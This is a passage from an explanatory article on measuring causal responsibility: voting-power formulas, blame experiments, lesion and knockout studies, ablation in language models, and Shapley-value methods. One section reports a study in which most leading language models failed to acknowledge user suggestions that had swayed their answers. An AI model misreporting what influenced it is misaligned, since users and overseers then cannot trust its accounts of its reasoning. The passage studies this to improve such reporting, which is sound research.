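
If the larger block of eight votes can split 4–4, that one change makes the smaller block of three decisive, which gives it a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The smaller block would still get 1/2 if it had a single vote and the larger one had a thousand. Halpern suggests weighting each change, which requires someone to choose the weights. If the weight is the number of votes in the block that changes, the block of three gets $1/(1+8)=1/9$.

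He also suggests counting how many changes would make an agent decisive. The larger block could have split its votes in eight other ways, and three of them (giving the winner five, four or three votes) make the smaller block decisive. The smaller block's degree of responsibility would then be 3/8. This method needs no weights, though it treats every split as equally important.

### Does causation come in degrees?

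Some philosophers want shares that do add up to 1. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees start from Wright's test and compare the number of sufficient sets in which each event is necessary. In a simple vote, the winner's supporters are interchangeable, so each gets the equal share shown in the table above. Between the closest result and a unanimous one, a voter's share falls only from 1/6 to 1/11, while the degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/6.

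The philosopher Alex Kaiserman distinguishes measures that treat causes as making a difference from measures that treat them as jointly producing the effect. That distinction explains most of the disagreement. Chockler and Halpern's formula measures how close the result came to depending on one vote, which matters to a campaign deciding where to send volunteers. A club dividing the cost of a joint decision cares instead about how much of the winning total each vote supplied, which an equal share describes.

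*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a test much like Wright's but allows for chance. It divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which agents could join a group. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of stopping the outcome gets a higher degree of responsibility than an agent with a 0.4 chance. This answers the objection that the simple count ignores likelihood, but the analyst needs to know the probabilities.

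Carolina Sartorio argues that causation has no degrees, so one cause is never more of a cause than another. Halpern similarly says that an event either is or isn't a cause under his definition, and he presents the degree of responsibility as a refinement of this yes-or-no classification. On this view, a voter in the 11–0 win is as much a cause as a voter in the 6–5 win, and only the number of spare votes differs. This seems right about Chockler and Halpern's formula, because $k$ counts changes to everything except the event itself.

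The view is harder to accept in the polluter case if the fish die only when the river contains at least 120 kilograms of waste. Both companies are then but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, yet the company that dumped 100 kilograms seems to have contributed more than the one that dumped 60. Someone who denies that causation comes in degrees can consistently reply that the first company only contributed more waste. A court would probably still divide the clean-up costs according to how many kilograms each company dumped.

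Falling back on the but-for test isn't a good alternative, because tests of this kind often leave nobody responsible for a group's decision, as *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out.

### How people assign responsibility

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested whether people's judgements follow the formula. Each participant joined three computer players in a team that counted triangles in complex diagrams. After every round, the participant rated how responsible each player was for the team's win or loss. Different participants played each of three versions of the game. In one, the team won if its errors added up to no more than 6. In another, it won if its best player was off by no more than 2, and in the third, it won only if every player was exactly right.

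Gerstenberg and Lagnado illustrate the game with a round in which the four players were off by 0, 1, 2 and 3. If everyone has to be right, the team loses, and three models of responsibility give different answers:

- A matching model, in which responsibility depends on the size of a player's error, assigns the most to the player who was off by 3.
- A simple counterfactual model assigns none to anybody, because correcting one player's error would leave two others.
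- Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns 1/3 to each of the three players who made an error, because two other players would have to improve before any one of them became decisive.

Participants' ratings varied with the rule for winning, and Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted these ratings better than the other two models did. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says only that the formula captures people's judgements "at a qualitative level". That caution seems sensible, since the other two models were quite simple.

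Later experiments in *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found a pattern that the formula does not capture. They used teams whose members had different roles. Two members are complements if the team needs both of them to succeed, and substitutes if one success is enough. In a simple example, a team wins if Ann and at least one of Bob and Carl succeed, but all three fail. Ann and Bob each have a degree of 1/2, because each needs one other change to become decisive. But a success by either Bob or Carl would have made Ann decisive, while only a success by Ann would have made Bob decisive.

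Zultan and colleagues found in all three experiments that people were sensitive to the number of such paths. Players got more blame for a loss when a complement had succeeded than when a substitute had. Halpern thinks a small change to the formula could take account of the number of paths, much as the 3/8 calculation does for blocks of votes.

Another possible reason to blame Ann more is that, before anyone acts, she is the only member the team can't win without. In *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) use the term criticality for how important a member seems to the outcome in advance. Their revised model combines criticality with how close the member came to making a difference. It accounts for the earlier results, and a new experiment that varied both factors supported it. That experiment is better evidence than a case like Ann's, where both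 factors would increase her blame.

However, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) found that people's judgements of how critical someone is are closely linked to thinking about responsibility. If people judge criticality partly by imagining whom they would hold responsible, a model that uses criticality to predict responsibility explains less than it appears to.

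In Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado's *Blame the Skilled*, participants judged teams of darts players, and both the players' performance and their skill affected the ratings. Chockler and Halpern's formula can account for skill only through the choice of which situations to allow.

Gerstenberg's *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* describes a more recent model in which people mentally simulate what would have happened otherwise. It predicts judgements about colliding objects and about responsibility when one agent helps or hinders another. This is a much wider range of cases than team games, which suggests that counting changes may be a shortcut people use when a situation has only a few discrete parts. Counting changes is still useful in engineering, even though it sometimes fails to predict people's judgements, because the number of faults a system can survive doesn't depend on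 whom people would blame.

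## Lesion analysis: removing one part at a time

The direct way to find out which faults a system can survive is to cause them. Neuroscientists study brain lesions, geneticists knock out genes, and machine learning researchers ablate components of neural networks. They disable one part, leave the rest alone and measure how far performance falls:

$$\text{loss}_i = v(\text{all parts}) - v(\text{all parts except } i),$$

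where $v$ is the performance with the listed parts working. If the loss is large, they infer that part $i$ contributes to the performance.

The loss alone shows only that disabling this part, in this way, with everything else in place, made this performance worse. To conclude that the part's job is to produce the performance, researchers also have to assume that the lesion affected only its target, that the other parts carried on as before, and that no other part can do the same work. They also have to assume that the test depends on a single function, because otherwise a failure won't show which function was lost.

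### Two heaters

Suppose two heaters warm a room on a cold day, and a comfortable room counts as 1.

| How the heaters combine | Both work | One works | Neither works | Loss from disabling one | Sum of the two losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each warms half the room | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If either heater is enough on its own, an investigator who disables them one at a time sees no loss and might scrap both. If both are needed, each seems to provide all the comfort, and the two losses add up to twice the outcome. The losses add up to the outcome itself only in the last row, where the heaters don't interact. Disabling both heaters together lowers the outcome by exactly 1 in every row, but removing one part at a time doesn't include that test.

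### Compensation, spreading damage and double dissociation

Compensation occurs when another part changes its behaviour after the lesion and makes up some of the loss, as the backup heater does. Like redundancy, it hides the removed part's contribution, but it can take time to develop. A patient may fail a task a week after a brain injury and manage it a year later, once other regions have taken over.

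Damage to one part can also disrupt intact parts. A leak in one radiator, for example, lowers the pressure in the whole circuit, so rooms with working radiators go cold. Neuroscientists call this effect diaschisis when it happens in the brain. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, note that it can affect sites with no direct connection to the damage. Diaschisis can undermine the main advantage of lesions over recordings, because a lesion that disturbs several regions no longer isolates one cause.

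Double dissociation is a standard way to strengthen the inference. If damage to one brain region impairs speech but not memory, the region may serve speech, or speech may simply be the harder task and be impaired first by any damage. If damage to another region impairs memory but not speech, difficulty alone can't explain both results. However, Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that each experiment still damages only one region, so a double dissociation can miss interactions between regions just as a single lesion can.

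### Breaking a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions and other neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

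| Games that failed | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". This holds even if only Donkey Kong needs one transistor and only Space Invaders needs another, which would form a double dissociation. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it relies on that operation while starting up. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

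The lesions showed that each of those 186 transistors was necessary for one game and not for the other two. But it would be a mistake to name a part's function after the task that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, so that a failure could be traced to that operation. Neuroscientists can rarely arrange this, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement.

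The result also depends on the kind of lesion. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on rather than removing it. Forcing them off could have produced different counts, just as a heater stuck off has a different effect from one stuck on.

Brown (2014) tells a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with faulty displays, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she has learned nothing about how the card draws a picture.

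### Knocking out yeast genes

The microprocessor experiment shows how a loss can mislead. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) measured how often removing a part that contributes causes no loss. They used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes, which calculates the fastest growth possible with the reactions that remain after genes are knocked out. They compared the effect of knocking out each gene alone with a score that averages its effect over many combinations of knockouts.

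Single knockouts revealed 131 genes that contribute to growth, and knocking out genes in combination revealed 215. Single knockouts therefore missed 84 of the 215 genes, or 39%, although the paper reports 33%.

The missing genes mattered little for overall growth. About 95% of the total contribution came from 101 essential genes, whose loss is fatal by itself. A cell can't grow unless it makes every one of its ingredients, so a gene that is indispensable for one ingredient is indispensable for growth, and a single knockout exposes it. Single knockouts did much worse when Deutscher and colleagues looked at 41 ingredients separately:

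| | Single knockouts | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genes linked to at least one ingredient | 148 | 341 |
| Links between genes and ingredients | 970 | More than 2,600 |

For some ingredients, single knockouts identified only a fifth of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for two-fifths of the total contribution. The fuller list, found by knocking out genes in combination, also made more biological sense. When Deutscher and colleagues grouped ingredients by the genes they shared, the amino acids fell into one group only when the combination data were used.

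Living yeast has the same kind of redundancy. In an earlier experiment, geneticists tested about 600,000 pairs of genes and found roughly 4,000 synthetic lethal pairs, in which losing both genes kills the yeast. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, and yeast can survive the loss of almost any of them alone.

Losing a gene that has a backup is less dangerous, because it does the cell little harm and mutations rarely destroy both copies. Deutscher and colleagues take seriously the argument that such a gene is therefore less important. But the argument is a poor guide to what the gene does, because a gene can be making an amino acid even when another gene could make it instead.

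The 39% figure comes from the model, and the share in real yeast could be higher or lower. Deutscher and colleagues think it could be higher, because they used a cautious statistical test to decide which genes contribute. But the model also assumes that cells compensate perfectly, always reaching the best growth still available after a knockout. Real cells may compensate less well, in which case single knockouts would reveal more genes. The model did underestimate the damage, predicting 13% fewer fatal single knockouts and 28% fewer fatal pairs than experimenters had found.

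Testing every combination is impractical. The model has about 200,000 groups of four genes where removing all four is fatal but removing only some of them is not, and these are scattered among billions of groups that are harmless to remove.

### A network small enough to check

A single lesion can miss a part's contribution when another part can do the same job. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that it can also make a part look vital when the system would do equally well with both that part and its neighbour removed. They studied an artificial neural network with 19 nodes and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. An algorithm modelled on evolution had produced the wiring, and the network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They disabled each node and connection in turn, and tested each lesion over 512 trials of 16 games.

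Silencing node 0 and all 11 of its connections made almost no difference, but cutting just one of those connections, the one from node 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

The wiring explains this. Node 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input node −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it.

| Lesion | What happens to node 0 | Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The loop holds it down | Normal |
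| Loop cut | Node −4 drives it unopposed | The player keeps doing nothing, and the score collapses |
| Connection from node −4 cut | Little excites it | Normal |
| Both cut | Little excites it | Recovers |
| Node 0 silenced | It can't be active | Normal |

In the Sprague effect, which neuroscientists first described in cats, a second lesion undoes the harm from a first. In this network, the loop was necessary only because the connection from node −4 existed. The network couldn't learn during the experiment, so the recovery came entirely from its wiring.

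Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the nodes' activity. Lesions that changed them more also lowered the score more, but the size of this change was unrelated to the ranking from combinations of lesions, which put node 0 first. The agreement between the two measurements is weak support for the single-lesion results, because both come from removing one part at a time.

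This was one tiny network, so the experiment can't show how common such wiring is in brains. But single lesions gave a misleading ranking even though every part was lesioned and the system had no hidden parts or noise in its wiring. These results support Fakhar and Hilgetag's recommendation to use single lesions to test specific hypotheses, not to map functions onto regions.

### What to put in place of a missing component

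Unlike a surgeon removing part of a brain, researchers who ablate a component of a neural network have to replace its output with some value, because later layers still need one as input. They commonly use zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. Another option is an optimised constant, the fixed value that harms performance least.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They studied language models judging whether statements are true, and paired each statement $x$ with an opposite version $x'$. If the component outputs $a(x)$ on one and $a(x')$ on the other, then replacing its output with $v$ gives a dose of

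$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x).$$

A dose of +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement.

Suppose a component outputs 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
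| Average, if half the statements are true | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, if nine in ten are true | 5.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Output on another statement | 6 or 4 | +1 or −1 | −1 or +1 |

Setting this component to zero sends a very strong "false" signal on every statement instead of removing the signal, so the model may misjudge true statements badly and false ones hardly at all. Replacing the component's output with its average removes the signal only if the sample is balanced between true and false statements. Using its output from another statement sometimes gives the right signal by chance. A researcher who compared only the drop in accuracy could therefore reach a different conclusion about the component from each method.

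Replacing a component's output with its average can also overstate the component's importance. If a component outputs only 0 or 10, its average of 5 is a value that the later layers never normally receive. This unfamiliar value may cause errors beyond those caused by losing the component's information. An optimised constant reduces this problem, because it can be a value that causes fewer of these extra errors. But both kinds of constant assign no importance to a component that always outputs the same number, even if the network would fail without that number, just as random switching assigned no importance to the heater where every day is cold.

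The names of these methods vary. An attention head is a component that sets how much weight to give each earlier word. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablating" a head to mean making it weight all those words equally, which removes its selectivity but still lets it pass on information.

### Do later layers repair the damage?

Language models often lose less performance than expected when a component is ablated, because later components change their output in ways that compensate. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of it to a step that rescales the model's internal signals and part to particular neurons. They concluded that this "self-repair" was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

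*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the apparent repair is present before anything is removed. A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total. The researchers compared the vectors from neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it during normal operation. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. This is a strong effect for vectors with thousands of entries, since unrelated ones would almost always score very close to 0.

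Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's contribution and observed how the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed in the direction of the missing contribution, which looks like compensation. They warn that removal is an extreme change that puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and that the apparent compensation might come from a separate mechanism.

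Ahmad and colleagues tested more directly whether the opposition exists before any damage. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the true-or-false verdict. The researchers varied the dose to those neurons in steps and measured the response of 81 small units further along. Of these units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas a unit that switched on to repair damage should stay level and then jump. Among the 68 were 52 that the paper calls counterweights, which push harder against the verdict as the main signal gets stronger. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

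A cooling unit in a heated room can also appear to compensate for a loss. Suppose a heater supplies 3 kilowatts, and the cooling unit always removes a third of whatever the heater supplies. Switching off the heater also stops the cooling, so the room loses 2 kilowatts of net heating instead of 3. Somebody watching only the cooling unit might think it had changed its behavior to make up for the lost heat, but it followed the same rule throughout.

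As with the contraceptive pill, the total effect (2 kilowatts) differs from the direct effect (3 kilowatts). Ablating a component while later layers can still respond measures the total effect, so a component with a large direct effect can look weak.

Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found the single explanation that earlier researchers doubted. Their evidence is good for one-word verdicts, but they tested little else. They selected units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth, and the proportional response breaks down at doses beyond −1, which setting a component to zero can easily produce. They also tested whether GPT-2, an older model, could work out which name completes a sentence, and seven of the ten components they could test fitted the pattern, all of them counterweights. GPT-2 is also one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no layer-by-layer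 reversal, so the two papers probably describe more than one mechanism.

### Withholding a piece of information

Researchers can also leave a model intact and remove part of its input. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Did the Model Use That?* to check whether language models correctly report what influenced their answers. They asked a question and included information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. Then they asked the question four more times without that information.

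The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the information, or didn't give it even with the information. The remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer exactly twice without the information, are not scored.

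Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on labels from the withholding test. This raised the score of one of them, Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 86%. The score averages accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, and guessing gives 50%.

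Four attempts are a rough test when a model's answers vary. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the test will by chance label an adopted suggestion influential 31% of the time, label it non-influential 31% of the time, and leave it unscored the rest of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also admit that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, and their test counts such information as non-influential. As with two heaters when either is enough, the model's own knowledge would have produced the answer and the suggestion might have too, so withholding the suggestion changes nothing. The definition still suits their purpose, which is to tell users whether an answer is independent of what they suggested. If the model would have given the same answer anyway, its agreement is extra evidence, however much it attended to the suggestion.

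The definition works less well when several sources agree. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and receives two passages that both state it. Withholding either passage leaves the other, so neither would count as influential under the test, even though the model needed at least one of them to answer. Zhou and colleagues used several pieces of information at once only when the pieces conflicted, so their results don't show how often this happens.

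## Shapley values: dividing an outcome among interacting parts

To discover that a model needs at least one of two passages, a researcher must withhold both, and a system with $n$ parts has $2^n$ combinations to test. The Shapley value summarizes the results as one number per part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players when the total depends on who takes part.

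### An average over orders

A coalition game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a worth to each group of players. In lesion research the players are the parts of a system, and the worth $v(S)$ of a set $S$ is the system's performance with only the parts in $S$ intact. The worth of the empty set has to be zero, so if the system's performance is not zero with every part disabled, the analyst subtracts that baseline from the worth of every set.

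Suppose all the parts are broken and an engineer repairs them one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which its repair raises performance:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders, and $P_i^R$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in order $R$.

For example, a room is comfortable if its boiler and at least one of its two radiators work. Suppose all three are broken and are repaired in a random order. Repairing the boiler makes the room comfortable unless the boiler is repaired first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Repairing a given radiator makes the room comfortable only if it is repaired after the boiler and before the other radiator. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each radiator's value is 1/6. Disabling one part at a time while the others work would instead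 give the boiler 1 and each radiator 0.

### The axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parts' shares add up to the performance of the whole system.
- Symmetry: two parts get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a part that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if performance is the sum of the scores on two tasks, a part's share is the sum of its shares for each task.

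Without additivity, the other three axioms would also allow a rule that divides the total equally among all parts that ever make a difference, which would give the boiler and both radiators 1/3 each.

Additivity excludes this rule because any game is a sum of simple games. In each simple game, a team $T$ produces a fixed amount $a(T)$ if all its members are intact and nothing otherwise. The first three axioms settle these simple games by giving each member an equal share and everyone else zero. Additivity then requires the shares in the full game to be

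$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{|T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of members. The amounts $a(T)$ are known as dividends, and they can be negative. If either of two heaters can warm a room, each has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1, which keeps the total at 1.

### Two heaters again

The Shapley value gives each heater one half in all three of the earlier two-heater systems:

| How the heaters combine | Added by the first one repaired | Added by the second | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
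| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each warms half the room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The value alone therefore can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Single lesions can, since they give losses of 0, 1 and 0.5.

The last column uses an interaction index from Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. It compares what two parts contribute as a single unit with what each contributes when the other is disabled:

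$$I_{ij}=\phi_{(ij)}-\phi_{i\,\text{without}\,j}-\phi_{j\,\text{without}\,i}.$$

If either heater is enough, the pair contributes 1 and each heater alone also contributes 1, so the index is $1-1-1=-1$. If both are needed, neither contributes anything alone, and the index is $1-0-0=+1$. In the room with a boiler, the index is −0.5 for the two radiators, which can replace each other, and +0.5 for the boiler paired with either radiator, since they work together.

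### The chance of being decisive

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 as a measure of voting power, averages over sets instead of orders:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. If the system either works or fails, and repairs never do harm, this is the chance that part $i$ is decisive when each of the other parts works or not on the toss of a fair coin. The boiler scores 3/4 and each radiator 1/4. These add up to 1.25, so they aren't shares of the outcome. In a majority vote among eleven people, each voter has a Banzhaf index of 0.25 and a Shapley value of 1/11, or 0.09.

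The Shapley value is also a part's chance of being decisive, but it assumes that all the other parts work with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Neither assumption describes a real heating system. If each part works 99% of the time, the boiler is decisive 99.99% of the time and a given radiator about 1% of the time. A landlord planning maintenance would do better to use those figures than 2/3 and 1/6.

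### From games to lesions

Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in 2004. They applied it to a neural model of how lampreys swim and to experiments that cooled parts of cats' brains to disable them temporarily. The same method produced the scores based on combinations of knockouts in yeast metabolism and of lesions in the network that played Space Invaders.

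Researchers can rarely test every combination of parts. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe two ways to work with incomplete data. If there are few parts, a program can learn from the available lesions and predict the missing results. They had 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, so they needed 256 scores per hemisphere, one for each combination, but had only 77 cases for the left and 72 for the right. If there are many parts, researchers can sample orders of the parts at random and average over the sample, though they often still need a program to predict the results.

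Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is more accurate than the individual predictions because it averages many of them, so their errors tend to cancel out. This works only if the errors are unbiased. A predictor that adds up the separate effect of each lesion, for example, would estimate every interaction as zero, whether or not the brain regions actually interact.

Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of knockouts and predicted the rest with a program that explained 79.6% of the variation in held-out results. They then kept only the largest dividends, which gave

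$$F=R_{18}\,(0.26V+0.17R_{24}+0.12E+0.20VR_{24}+0.15VE+0.10R_{24}E).$$

Here $R_{18}$, $V$, $R_{24}$ and $E$ are 1 if the genes *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* and *ELG1* are intact and 0 if not. Splitting each term equally among its genes gives shares of about 0.43, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14. (The fifth gene, *CTF18*, contributed about 4% in the full analysis but appears in none of the large terms.)

The separate terms are more informative than the shares. *REV3* makes an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, and *RAD24* and *ELG1* are thought to help load such enzymes onto the DNA. But *RAD24* and *ELG1* still contribute when *REV3* is missing, so Kaufman and colleagues inferred that another copying enzyme is probably involved and suggested a candidate.

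They also reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had used lasers to destroy up to eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of destroyed and intact pairs. One pair, ASE, contributed most to finding each of four attractive chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that worms did better on average without it. This fits other evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxins.

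### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true contributions of regions in a patient's brain, so Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) tested four methods on simulated data in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They took the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and calculated what each patient's performance would be if it depended on only one or two areas. Then they checked whether the methods could find those areas.

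The table compares the Shapley method with lesion-symptom mapping, which tests one area at a time. Accuracy is the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not.

| Invented function | Accuracy of symptom mapping | Accuracy of Shapley method | Shapley credit given to wrong areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One area, intact or damaged | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Two areas, both needed | 35% | 100% | 0% |
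| Two areas, either enough | 47% | 93% | 12% |
| Product of two areas' intactness | 33% | 59% | 18% |
| Average of two areas' intactness | 33% | 64% | 19% |

Symptom mapping does badly because a blocked artery damages neighbouring areas together, so an area can look important because its neighbour is important. A machine learning method that also considers all the areas at once did about as well as the Shapley method, so the advantage doesn't come from game theory alone.

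The results are much weaker in the last two rows, where performance falls gradually with damage, as it often does in patients. Zavaglia and colleagues also tried several ways of training the predictors and kept the most accurate, which may make both of the better methods look better than they are. The test measures whether a method finds the right areas, which is easier than dividing credit correctly between them. For example, Zavaglia and colleagues call the average in the last row "redundant", but neither area can replace the other in it.

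### Strokes and movement

In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) studied 272 patients six months after a stroke to find which parts of the brain support movement of the left arm and leg. They divided the brain into 150 regions and nerve tracts, plus one part for everything else. They trained a program to predict weakness from the lesions, sampled 1,000 orders of the parts, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled sets of patients. Then they discarded the smallest contributors and started again, until the discarded parts together had no significant effect.

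Three nerve pathways in the right hemisphere remained. Two, the internal capsule and the corticospinal tract, are well known to carry movement signals. The third connects the cortex to the cerebellum, and its role is less certain.

The motor cortex, which also controls movement, did not appear. Toba and colleagues suggest that patients may have recovered from damage there, or that too few patients had such damage. Only ten had lesions in the part of the map that included it. Lesions of the internal capsule and the corticospinal tract tended to occur together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that such correlations can bias the predictor.

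The predictor was right for 95% of patients, but predicting no weakness on the left for everyone would have been right for 89%, because only 30 of the 272 patients had it. The study is reasonable evidence that the method can find major pathways from clinical data, but poor evidence that a region it omits doesn't matter.

### Virtual lesions in a model brain

In a simulation, researchers can make as many lesions as they have computing time for. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (*A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, 2025) modelled 219 regions of the human cortex, using brain scans of 70 healthy people to set the connections. They lesioned a region by setting all its connections to zero, and measured how combinations of lesions changed the activity of every other region. Their main experiment used about 480 million virtual lesions, and the whole study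 about 7.2 billion. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 orderings of the regions barely changed the results.

Regions influenced others they had no direct connection to. The pattern closely matched a simple measure in which signals spread along every path and fade with each step ($R^2=0.88$). The first six steps accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in influence. The most influential regions were highly connected hubs, which could affect each other strongly through many parallel paths even if their direct connection was weak. Replacing the linear equations for each region with more complex ones barely changed the pattern.

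Fakhar and colleagues describe this as the influence regions would have if each were maximising its influence, and they say this assumption needs testing. The calculation doesn't depend on the assumption, because the simulated regions follow fixed equations and make no choices. The results also describe the model better than the brain, since the linear model's correlations between regions' activity only weakly matched those measured in people (a correlation of 0.23).

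### Contributions that a part adds itself

A lesion removes everything that passes through a part, including signals that began elsewhere. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) aims to credit each variable only with the variation it adds. In the paper's example, train B waits for train A, and train C waits for train B. If A is late, B and C are late too, but B shouldn't get credit for a delay it only passed on.

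Suppose the delays follow a simple chain:

$$A=N_A,\qquad B=A+N_B,\qquad C=B+N_C.$$

Each $N$ is the delay that a train itself adds. These added delays are independent, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $C=N_A+N_B+N_C$, so C's delay has a variance of 6. The intrinsic causal contribution of A is 4, that of B is 1, and the remaining 1 comes from C itself.

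A variable's intrinsic contribution is how much learning its own noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If noise terms interact, this reduction depends on which other terms are already known, so Janzing and colleagues use the Shapley formula to average it over all orders in which the terms could be learned.

They also describe an intervention that matches this definition. It lets B inherit its usual delay from A, but replaces the extra delay B would have added with a random draw from the usual range. An ordinary intervention would set B's departure time regardless of A.

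Shapley values calculated from ordinary interventions divide the variance differently. Fixing A's delay removes 4 units of C's variance, fixing B's removes 5, and fixing both also removes 5. A contributes 4 if it is fixed first and 0 if it is fixed second, an average of 2. B contributes 5 if it is fixed first and 1 if it is fixed second, an average of 3.

| Method | Train A | Train B |
| --- | --- | --- |
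| Intrinsic contribution | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value from fixing the delays | 2 | 3 |

If B added no delay of its own, its intrinsic contribution would be 0, but the other method would still attribute to B half of the variance that comes from A.

Janzing and colleagues consider both kinds of influence valid. A railway company looking for the source of delays needs the first row. The second row is closer to what a dispatcher needs when deciding whether B should wait for A.

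The intrinsic contribution depends on how far back the model goes. If an analyst leaves out train A, all the delay that B inherited is counted as B's own, and B's contribution rises from 1 to 5. Janzing and colleagues accept this because anyone who doesn't know the original source will naturally credit whoever passed the information on.

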